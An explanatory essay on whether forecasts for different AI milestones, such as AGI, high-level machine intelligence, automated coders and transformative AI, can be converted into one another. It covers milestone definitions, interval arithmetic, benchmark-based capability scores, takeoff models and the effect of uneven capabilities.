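# Whether forecasts for different AI milestones can be converted into one another

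## The milestones and what converting a forecast requires

Forecasts of advanced AI estimate when AI systems will reach some stated level of ability, use or influence. Some forecasters date the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Others date the automation of AI research, the automation of all human labour, or a change in society comparable to the industrial revolution. Such an event is a milestone once someone has written down what would count as its arrival. People often convert a date for one milestone into a date for another by adding or subtracting a few years. Whether this conversion is legitimate depends on how the two milestones are related.

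The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, put AGI at 2050. Eli Lifland, who contributed a forecast to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company will exist by mid-2032. The two dates are nearly eighteen years apart, but they are for different events, so the panel and Lifland might not disagree.

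To compare them, a reader has to know exactly what the institute asked. It counts a system as AGI if it is commercially available, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The forecast is for when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. (A footnote to the same post words the definition differently, with top human performance as the bar.) The date is also conditional. The median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and 2050 is the median arrival date if it does. A single forecaster with those numbers would reach an overall probability of 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), some years after 2050. The reader also needs to know whether such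 an AGI has to come after Lifland's coder, and how long after it would come.

### The definitions

OpenAI's 2018 Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by language models and checked by the researchers, points out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. As a result, people can disagree about whether the same system qualifies. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met the definition, but Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed because the model could not, for example, manage a profitable vending machine. OpenAI's newer principles give AGI less weight, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines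 its mission* (2026).

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, lists tests instead. For Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which now runs under the name "weakly general AI", a single unified system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
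- score at least 90% on Winograd problems, which turn on what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms on less than 100 hours of play.

The platform's harder question, on "general AI", has different requirements, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. Given suitable robot hardware, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions. It must also score at least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in a broad question-and-answer dataset, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Both questions resolve to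 the date of the first public description of the system, so a secret system would not count until someone described it publicly.

Transformative AI is a different kind of milestone. According to Sarma and colleagues, Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later modellers often quantified this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

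Surveys of AI researchers use two more terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, even though the two definitions sound nearly equivalent. Sarma and colleagues cite an older and much less demanding definition of HLMI, from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, under which machines need only "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

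The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has mostly replaced the word AGI with narrower terms. One is the automated coder, which is Lifland's milestone. It is defined by a hypothetical test in which a present-day AI company loses all its human coders and gives the AI 5% of its compute (computing capacity). The AI passes if the work would go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The group uses top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) to mean AI that equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. With the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, TED-AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, although it only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at one time, using half of the country's AI compute.

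### Capability, deployment and effect

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often conflate. Capability existence is when a system with a given ability first exists anywhere, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment is when people have built that ability into widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation onset is when the ability measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a large scale. AI researchers typically forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right.

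Most of the milestones above specify a capability, but nearly all of them also include a condition that could change the date without any change in what AI can do.

| Milestone | Stage | Condition besides ability |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI | Capability | None stated |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | Capability | Public description |
| General AI, Metaculus | Capability | Public description, suitable robot hardware |
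| HLMI | Capability | Cheaper than human workers |
| FAOL | Capability, by its wording | Cheaper than human workers |
| Automated coder | Capability | Runs on 5% of the company's compute |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Capability | Any tenth of remote jobs on half of US AI compute |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Capability and commercial release | Cost limit, agreement of the panel |
| Transformative AI | Effect on society | Enough deployment to produce the effect |

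Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question is only whether machines *could be built* to do each job. People might keep working in an occupation for decades after it became automatable.

No milestone in the table is defined by deployment alone. Cotra's own proposal in Planned Obsolescence gives deployment more weight than any of them does. It is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems together with the chips, power supply and robots they would need to go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. Companies could have AI capable of all this and still miss the milestone because humans were still building and repairing the power plants. A milestone can also be defined by money. *Forecasting AGI*, a 2025 review of prediction markets, mentions an apparent agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that treats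 AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. It also mentions markets on whether OpenAI will *announce* AGI. OpenAI could easily build such a system, earn the profits and announce AGI in three different years.

The stages come in a fixed order only for a single capability, since a system has to exist before anyone can deploy it. But one capability can have effects before another exists. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expects AI to have broad societal impact before AGI. The date for an effect can therefore be earlier than the date for a different capability.

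### The arithmetic

Write T_A for the arrival date of milestone A and T_B for that of milestone B. Then

T_B = T_A + D

where D is the interval between them. This is true of any two events, since D is just the difference. The formula becomes useful only when somebody knows something about D without already knowing T_B. They need the order, because D is negative if B comes first. They need a distribution for D, and a best guess will not do in its place. They also need to know how D depends on T_A, that is, whether an early A tends to bring a short wait for B or a long one.

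Adding the median interval between two milestones to the median date of the first can give the wrong median date for the second. Suppose A arrives in 2030 with probability 60% and in 2050 with probability 40%, and B follows after one year with probability 60% and after twenty years with probability 40%. If date and interval are independent, B arrives in 2031 with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The next possible date is 2050, which brings the total to 60%, so the median for B is 2050. Adding the median interval of one year to A's median date of 2030 gives 2031, which is nineteen years too early.

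Suppose now that the interval depends on A's date. If the short wait always follows an early A, B has a 60% chance of arriving by 2031. If the long wait follows an early A as often as the forecasts for A and D allow, the chance drops to 20%. Those two forecasts are the same throughout.

Forecasters disagree about this dependence. In the AI Futures Project's model, an earlier automated coder tends to come with a faster takeoff (the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding humans), partly because some of the same parameters drive both. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague there, is not sure that is right. He suggests that if the coder comes late, so much compute will have accumulated that takeoff could be extremely fast. Cotra makes a similar argument about deployment in Planned Obsolescence. She doubts that adoption within the AI industry will lag capabilities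 by more than a couple of years. If the capabilities take several more years to arrive, she expects companies to have already automated much of their work with earlier systems, which would make the last step quick.

With a distribution for D, the 2032 and 2050 forecasts can be compared. Lifland gives a 60% chance that superintelligence, AI far above the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, arrives within three years of the automated coder. Such a system would presumably meet the ability requirement in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. If the length of the interval is independent of the coder's date, his forecasts imply at least a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of superintelligence by mid-2035, and more if an earlier coder makes a shorter interval more likely. The panel's medians imply roughly a 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Commercial release, the cost limit and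 the panel's vote might explain some delay, but probably not enough to account for the gap. The forecasts therefore do disagree, which the two headline dates alone don't show, but it is unclear whether the panel differs from Lifland about when the coder will arrive or about the years after it.

People often combine or relabel forecasts for different milestones without adjusting them, which amounts to setting D to zero. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviewed forecasts under the joint heading "TAI/AGI" (TAI is transformative AI) and averaged several of them to get a combined median of 2045. These included a median of 2043 from the forecasting team Samotsvety, for a system that passes an adversarial Turing test, and Karnofsky's 2060, for transformative AI. Epoch warned readers that the forecasts were for slightly different things. The AI Futures Project likewise describes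 a 2020 report by Cotra as predicting AGI, and notes in a footnote that the report was technically about transformative AI.

### Stable interval, known order, no known order

Two milestones are commensurable if a forecast for one determines, or at least tightly limits, a forecast for the other. Milestones can be more or less commensurable.

Conversion works best when the interval D between A and B is narrow and about the same whenever A arrives. Adding D years then converts a date for A, or the whole distribution, into a forecast for B. Forecasters sometimes estimate such intervals directly. Alongside *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022), Metaculus lists a question on how many years after the silver Turing test an AGI system will follow. The estimate from 41 forecasters was 1.33 years, with a range of 1.07 to 2.84. The page for Metaculus' *When will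 the first weakly general AI system be devised* at one point showed an estimate of 42.2 months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. Each of these is a single estimate for all arrival dates, so it leaves out the dependence on T_A that changed the answer from 20% to 60% in the made-up case.

Often a forecaster knows only the order. If B entails A, meaning that nothing can count as B without also counting as A, then B cannot come first, and for every year t

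P(B by t) ≤ P(A by t).

The AI Futures Project builds one such link into its definitions by requiring a superhuman AI researcher, which can fully automate AI research, to also qualify as an automated coder. Lifland's 50% for the coder by mid-2032 therefore caps his probability for the researcher by that date at 50%. More generally, if reaching milestone B implies having reached milestone A, a person who gives A 60% by 2035 can give B any probability up to 60% by then without contradiction. Similarly, a person who gives B 30% by 2035 must give A at least 30%. These limits help catch inconsistent forecasts, such as 70% for B and 60% for A, but they are almost useless for estimating when a milestone will be reached.

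A milestone's name does not reliably show which other milestones it entails. Metaculus's "general AI" question is harder than its "weakly general AI" question but drops the SAT, the Winograd problems and the Atari game. A system could build the model Ferrari and pass every exam the harder question lists without anyone having shown that it can explore Montezuma's Revenge, so under the written rules the harder question could resolve first. AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it does not strictly entail an automated coder either, because a system that handles 90% of a programmer's tasks still leaves some to humans, and an automated coder has to replace the whole staff.

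For other pairs, either milestone could realistically come first. *Forecasting AGI* gives the clearest example, from the same "general AI" question. An AI that can do every purely intellectual task might arrive while robots still cannot assemble the model car, in which case AGI in the ordinary sense would come before the Metaculus date. Or a system might pass all four tests but lack the independence to replace remote workers, in which case AGI would come after that date. Neither case is far-fetched, since AI capabilities are jagged, far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others. D could therefore be positive or negative, and a forecast for A sets no logical limit on B. Someone who expects all these abilities to rise together may still treat the order as settled, but that expectation is a claim about how AI progresses and doesn't follow from the milestones' definitions.

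## The view that the milestones lie on one line of progress

The belief that all AI abilities rise together amounts to a simple model. A single quantity C measures how capable the best AI systems are, and each milestone is a level of it. Milestone A arrives when C reaches the level c_A, and B arrives when C reaches c_B. If C grows by r units a year, the interval between them is

D = (c_B − c_A) / r

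A forecaster who knows the two levels and the growth rate r can convert any date for A into a date for B. The order of the milestones is also certain, because a rising quantity passes the lower level first. The conversion requires that such a quantity exists, that the forecaster knows the level at which each milestone lies, and that r stays predictable between them.

### One score for many benchmarks

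Researchers test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in mathematics, programming, science and so on. Most models have taken only a few of the available benchmarks, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a method for putting all the results on one scale. Each model m gets a single capability score C_m. Each benchmark b gets a difficulty H_b and a slope α_b, and the predicted result is

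score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − H_b))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing nearly every problem to solving nearly all of them. Ho and colleagues fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible pairs, but the method can compare two models that never took the same test, by way of other models that took both of their tests.

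Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out.

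One number per model accounts for most of the variation in benchmark results. Ho and colleagues report that their formula explains an average of 71% of the variation (R² = 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. They fitted the formula to these same scores, so the figures measure how well one number summarises known results and are weaker evidence of how well it would predict results on a new benchmark.

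Ho and colleagues also tested conversion more directly, by using capability scores to predict the time horizons estimated by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model completes at a given success rate. The tasks are mostly in software and research. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with a known horizon to fit a straight line from capability score to the logarithm of the horizon, then checked the line on the other 40%, where R² was 0.85. Most individual benchmarks predicted the horizon less well, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. Converting one measure of progress into another therefore works rather well, at least for existing models.

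Benchmarks also tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI points out that some of this agreement is due to the passage of time. A 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost anything, so two benchmarks with results from many years will correlate even if the skills they test are largely unrelated.

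Whether AI abilities will keep rising together depends largely on why they have done so until now. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for work on each. Both narrow and general progress have precedents. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, whereas early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

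Benchmark scores would look about the same in a deep world as in a contingent one, but forecasts would convert more widely in the deep world. There, a shared underlying ability drives progress on many tasks, so conversion should work even for a milestone that nobody is aiming at. In a contingent world, abilities improve together only because developers work on all of them, so conversion works only for abilities that developers keep paying to improve.

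Epoch AI found what it calls weak evidence for the contingent world using principal component analysis, which identifies the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first, general component captured about half of the variance. A much smaller second component, only borderline significant, was associated with strength at agentic tasks (multi-step work on a computer) and weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, but that apparently did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

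Even a perfect general factor across 41 benchmarks would be no evidence about work that none of them covers. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treats AI models as test subjects and benchmarks as a battery of cognitive tests, and notes that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and are far from covering the full range of economically useful tasks. HLMI and FAOL require all of those tasks, including the physical ones.

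Placing a milestone on the scale is also hard. Ho and colleagues were least certain about the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, and think they probably overestimated it, because few models had scored well on them yet. A score near zero lies on the flat bottom of an S-curve, so it gives little idea of how far away 50% is. The milestones people most want to forecast are at least as hard to place, because no system has met them and most have no test. GPT-5 has a capability score of 2.65 on the paper's original scale, and Ho and colleagues say it is unclear what a score of 3 would mean.

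The growth rate has also changed. An analysis of the trend found a break in April 2024, with the best models improving by 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. A gap of one unit, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, takes 2.8 years to close at the first rate and 1.5 at the second. A forecaster who correctly estimated the gap between two milestones in 2023 and divided it by the growth rate at the time would have predicted an interval about twice as long as the later rate implies.

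### Ordinary work tasks

Benchmarks don't represent jobs well, so evidence from real work matters more for milestones like HLMI. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on examples of more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. People with experience of the work gave over 60,000 ratings of the models' answers. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

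The study tested whether AI progress comes as "crashing waves", with AI going from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on one narrow set of tasks after another, or as a "rising tide", with AI improving gradually on almost everything. It measured how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A steep fall would mean that a modest improvement suddenly brings a new band of longer tasks within reach.

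The average success rate across all the models was 60%, and it fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in task length. Newer frontier models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

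This is good evidence for the one-line view, at least for written work. It also suggests that stricter and looser standards might converge. Across all the models, 60% of answers were good enough to use and 27% were better than an average worker's. Mertens and colleagues project that these shares will rise to 88–97% and 78–91% by 2030. They call this an upper bound because it depends on progress keeping its recent pace.

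Gradual progress can also put milestones far apart, though. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that rate, going from 90% success to 95% would take more than two years, and going from 90% to 99% would take between seven and nine. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires 90% of the useful tasks in each occupation it covers, while HLMI requires every task. A success rate on individual answers is not a share of tasks, so these figures illustrate how large the gap between the two milestones could be but don't convert one into the other.

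The researchers kept only tasks from the catalogue where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which excluded purely physical work. Even among these tasks, average success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the text-based side of installation, maintenance and repair. Longer tasks were clearly harder for AI in about half of the job families, while task length made no detectable difference in the rest. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the relationship between length and success does not carry over from one kind of work to another, which makes it hard to use a time horizon in programming to predict when legal work will be automated.

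### How one milestone brings on the next

If abilities have risen together only because companies paid for all of them, the pattern could stop. A causal link between abilities would be more reassuring, because progress in one would then be a reason to expect progress in another. The AI Futures Project built its three-stage model around such links.

The first stage ends with the automated coder. The model starts from METR's time horizons, extends the trend, and relies on a guess about the horizon an AI would need to replace a company's coders. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, for the help AI already gives to AI research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

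The second stage runs from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher. The coder can implement any experiment but may be worse than the best humans at research taste, the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Automated coding speeds up research, though a shortage of compute for running experiments limits the gain. Faster research produces better AI, which has better taste. The length of this stage depends on how good the AI's taste is when the coder arrives and how quickly that taste improves.

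In the third stage, AI matches the best human researcher and can do all the research that improves AI, including its own research taste. This leads first to top-expert-dominating AI and then to superintelligence. The project defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In this account, a forecaster can calculate the interval between two milestones from the speed of research and whatever holds research up, instead of treating it as an unexplained fact about a trend. But the calculation is about AI research, and the definitions of AGI, HLMI and top-expert-dominating AI cover much more than that. The project says that its model handles general capabilities only "very roughly". A forecaster who uses the model to get from an automated coder to AGI has to assume that an AI that excels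 at AI research will also excel, or soon excel, at medicine, management and everything else in the definition. The model doesn't establish this assumption, though it may well be true.

Ajeya Cotra extends the causal argument to the physical economy in Planned Obsolescence. She defines three thresholds by what would happen to a sector if its humans or its AI disappeared.

- **Adequacy:** without humans, the sector would still produce something. Farming is nowhere near this, since tractors and harvesters with nobody to run them would just sit there.
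- **Parity:** losing the AI would slow the sector down more than losing the humans.
- **Supremacy:** the sector would produce more without humans. Chess is already like this, because a human partner can only hold a computer back.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI, from chip factories to power plants. This gives six milestones. Within one sector, their order follows from the definitions, so conversion between them at least starts from a known order. Losing the AI cannot reduce output by more than 100%, so at parity losing the humans must reduce it by less than 100%, which meets the definition of adequacy. At supremacy, losing the humans does not reduce output at all, so AI has also passed parity.

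The definitions do not link the two sectors, so Cotra links them with a causal argument. She writes that at research parity the field would in effect have millions of researchers where it now has thousands, and progress would speed up so much that research supremacy would follow within a year. The resulting systems could probably learn new skills, including operating robots, mining, electrical engineering and making semiconductors, from far less data than people have to provide today. Reaching the three production milestones would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. She also thinks production supremacy would entail supremacy at practically any physical task with a measurable outcome, because the supply chain for AI needs such a wide range of skills.

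The step from research to production is the least well supported. It relies on a prediction that AI research will yield systems that learn physical skills efficiently, and building the machines could take much longer than learning to use them. The earlier steps are hard to date. Cotra notes that adequacy in AI research would be hard to observe, since no company would hand its research over to AI that was only just capable of doing it. She thinks it could conceivably have happened already. If forecasters can't tell when a milestone was reached, they can't date the next one by counting years from it.

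### How far apart two points on the line are

The causal models also differ in how they translate capability into automation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note by Thomas Kwa from February 2026, replaces the AI Futures Project's 33 parameters with eight. One reason was that changing a single parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

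If an earlier milestone in the AI Futures Project's chain moved, every later one would move as well, so the chain cannot produce a precise forecast for any milestone from what people now know about time horizons. Conversion could still work, because the intervals between milestones could in principle stay the same even if all the dates shifted by two decades.

Kwa's model drops the time horizon and treats coding and research taste as one skill. AI can do a fraction f of the tasks in AI research, and f depends on effective compute E, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

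f = σ(v (log E − log E_half))

E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation increases with further gains in effective compute. As f rises, human researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, which speeds up research and makes E grow faster. The median simulation passes 99% automation in late 2032. Kwa takes this result as a sign that the AI Futures Project's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification, though his model does not cover the takeoff that follows.

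This is nearly a pure version of the one-line view, since it treats every milestone in AI research as a value of f. But the growth in effective compute needed to get from one value to another is extremely uncertain. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. To get from 50% automation to 99%, effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(4.6/v), which is about a thousand at the low end of his range and about 240 million at the high end. More compute and better algorithms might provide a thousandfold increase in a few years, but a 240-million-fold increase in that time is much less likely, even with AI speeding up the research.

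Kwa's model gives no date for full automation because its curve approaches 100% without reaching it, which he chose as a conservative assumption. The AI Futures Project's curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so at some level of capability AI can do all of it. Two models can therefore agree closely about when AI will do nearly all of the work but disagree completely about when it will do all of it, purely because they assume different shapes for the top of the curve, which nobody has yet observed.

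### What a fast takeoff would change

A fast enough takeoff would make many of these differences small. If self-improvement took AI from automating coding to outperforming every human expert within months, it would hardly matter which milestone in between a forecaster picked.

In the model behind *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, five would take 2.8 years and an endless series would take 3.3, so milestones several doublings apart would arrive almost together. In the median case of the project's newer model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved. Five doublings would then take 7.4 years if the first again took a year, though more compute and better coding would shorten that. Successive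 doublings get faster in 38% of the newer model's simulations. In some simulations superintelligence follows the superhuman researcher within months, and in others the acceleration stalls until more compute arrives.

The argument is therefore useful only to people who already expect a fast takeoff, and only for milestones that come after it starts. It can't help estimate how long the automated coder will take to arrive. It also assumes that the milestones depend on what AI can do, so it is weaker for milestones whose timing depends on factories or customers.

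Definitions still matter when the milestones are only a few years apart. Cotra expects a rapid sequence, but in Planned Obsolescence she argues that definitions matter more to people with short timelines, because changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple a forecast of a few years. For example, her own definition of full automation of AI research requires that firing the leading company's whole technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, a threshold she says is arbitrary. If one threshold were two years away and another five, the three-year difference would be small compared with the gap between 2047 and 2116 in the survey of researchers, but it would matter a lot to a government that has to prepare in time.

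### Why reviews pool forecasts

Forecasts for different milestones have mostly moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts had shifted towards earlier dates in expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, and for HLMI, FAOL and transformative AI. Forecasters would make such changes if they saw the milestones as points on one line, since evidence of faster progress would then bring all of them closer.

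The sizes of the changes fit this view much less well. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the median for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. If the interval between them were fixed, both would have moved by the same amount, but it shrank from 104 years to 69. A forecaster who added the 2022 interval to the new HLMI median would have predicted an FAOL median 35 years too late.

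Sarma and colleagues think the agreement across independent methods strengthens the signal. It probably does, but the methods are less independent than they look, because researchers and prediction-market traders all saw ChatGPT's release in late 2022. That event could have moved their forecasts together whether or not the milestones are closely related. Recent revisions have also moved forecasts later instead of earlier. In the year to February 2026, the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved about two years later, and the AI Futures Project's new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one did.

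Still, the shared movement gives reviewers a reason to put forecasts for different milestones side by side. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from an organisation that gives careers advice, does this with five groups:

| Group and date of forecast | What they forecast | 25% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies, January 2025 | AGI, with no clear definition | 2026 |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI | About 2032 |
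| Metaculus, January 2025 | AGI, four conditions including robotics | 2027 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Same as Metaculus | 2047 |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | Same as Metaculus | About 2029 |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting political events. The review gives some weight to every group and concludes that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility, although many expect it to take much longer.

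Leaving aside the company leaders, whose target is vague, the widest gap in the table is between two groups that the review says have the same target. Metaculus gives a 25% chance by 2027, and the superforecasters give the same chance by 2047. Part of that twenty-year gap is due to timing, since the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT. But if forecasters can differ this much about one milestone, using a single definition would not have made the forecasts in the table agree. A few years of error from mixing definitions is tolerable for a conclusion as loose as "before 2030 is realistic".

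A precise pooled date is harder to defend. The AI Futures Project cites a dashboard that combines Metaculus and Manifold forecasts and gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. If the combined questions have different criteria, 2030 is not a forecast of any particular event, so nobody will be able to check whether it was right.

Correcting for the different definitions before pooling the forecasts would be better, but the direction of the correction is not always clear. For example, 80,000 Hours calls the definition in the Metaculus question on general AI both too strict and too lenient. The question could resolve before or after AI can replace remote workers, so a reviewer converting the Metaculus date to a date for that milestone would not know whether to add or subtract years.

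## The objection from uneven capabilities

Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in 2026 that the differences between definitions of AGI no longer look as harmless as they once did. AI's capabilities are very uneven, so she thinks it will probably meet different definitions at widely separated dates. If AI had progressed smoothly, say from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met them all at about the same time.

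Toner pictures AGI as a cloud of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, people could say "AGI" and others would know roughly what they meant. The best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Serious people claimed that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) checked the AI of the time against four prominent definitions of AGI and concluded that it met none of them in full. One definition, from researchers at Google DeepMind, has several levels. AI had reached "emerging AGI" but not "competent AGI", which requires it to match the median skilled human across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A forecast of "AGI" based on that definition could therefore have already come true or not, depending on which level the forecaster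 meant.

Some researchers go further and say that AGI isn't a coherent thing to forecast, because there is no single dimension to track and no agreed way to combine different domains. Sarma and colleagues reply that a definition requiring expert performance at *all* tasks is still coherent, however uneven AI is. But it is hard to judge how close a system is to meeting that definition. A system that beats humans in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

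### Two abilities instead of one

A toy model shows how unevenness interferes with conversion. Replace the single capability C with two abilities, x and y, which both start at 0. Milestone A needs x = 4. Milestone B needs x = 6 and y = 6, so it arrives only when the slower of the two gets there. If x grows by r_x a year and y by r_y, then

T_A = 4 / r_x

T_B = the later of 6 / r_x and 6 / r_y

| Growth of x per year | Growth of y per year | A arrives | B arrives | Interval |
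|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | Year 4 | Year 12 | 8 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | Year 2 | Year 12 | 10 years |

A arrives in the same year in the first two rows, but the interval is four times as long in the second. A forecaster could not work out which row applies from any amount of information about A, because A does not depend on y.

Conversion does worse in the third row, where faster progress in x brings A forward by two years but doesn't change when B arrives. A forecaster who sees A arrive early and moves the forecast for B earlier too will be wrong, because the wait from A to B is now two years longer.

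Milestones that need different abilities can also arrive in either order. Let C be a milestone that needs only y = 3. If y grows by 1 a year, C arrives in year 3, a year before A. If y grows by 0.5 a year, C arrives in year 6, two years after A. B can't arrive before A, because x must pass 4 to reach 6. Todd gives a realistic example. AI that is superb at scientific research but can't do most other jobs might transform society, in which case transformative AI would come before AGI. AGI would come first if AI became broadly competent and society then took decades to change.

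Unevenness alone does not prevent conversion, though. Suppose y starts three units behind x and both grow by 1 a year. B then arrives in year 9, five years after A, so anyone who knows about the lag can convert a forecast for A into one for B by adding five years. The conversion fails when the abilities grow at different or unpredictable speeds, so the objection needs evidence of that, not just evidence that AI is good at some things and bad at others.

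### Differences within computer work

METR's estimated time horizons vary widely between kinds of task. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use, where the AI has to look at a screen and click in the right place, are 40 to 100 times shorter.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in software and reasoning doubled every two to six months. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 40 to 100 is only about two years of progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports exponential trends in other domains, starting from different levels. If the trends stay parallel, visual computer use will lag by a constant amount of time, and forecasts can still be converted. METR warns that the data for many of the benchmarks are noisy.

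Other differences look less stable. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need new ideas. He estimates that the 50% time horizon on these tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and finds a factor well above 100 plausible. He had expected a factor of about 4. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, he thinks the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. Horizons on two sets of ordinary computer tasks could therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60.

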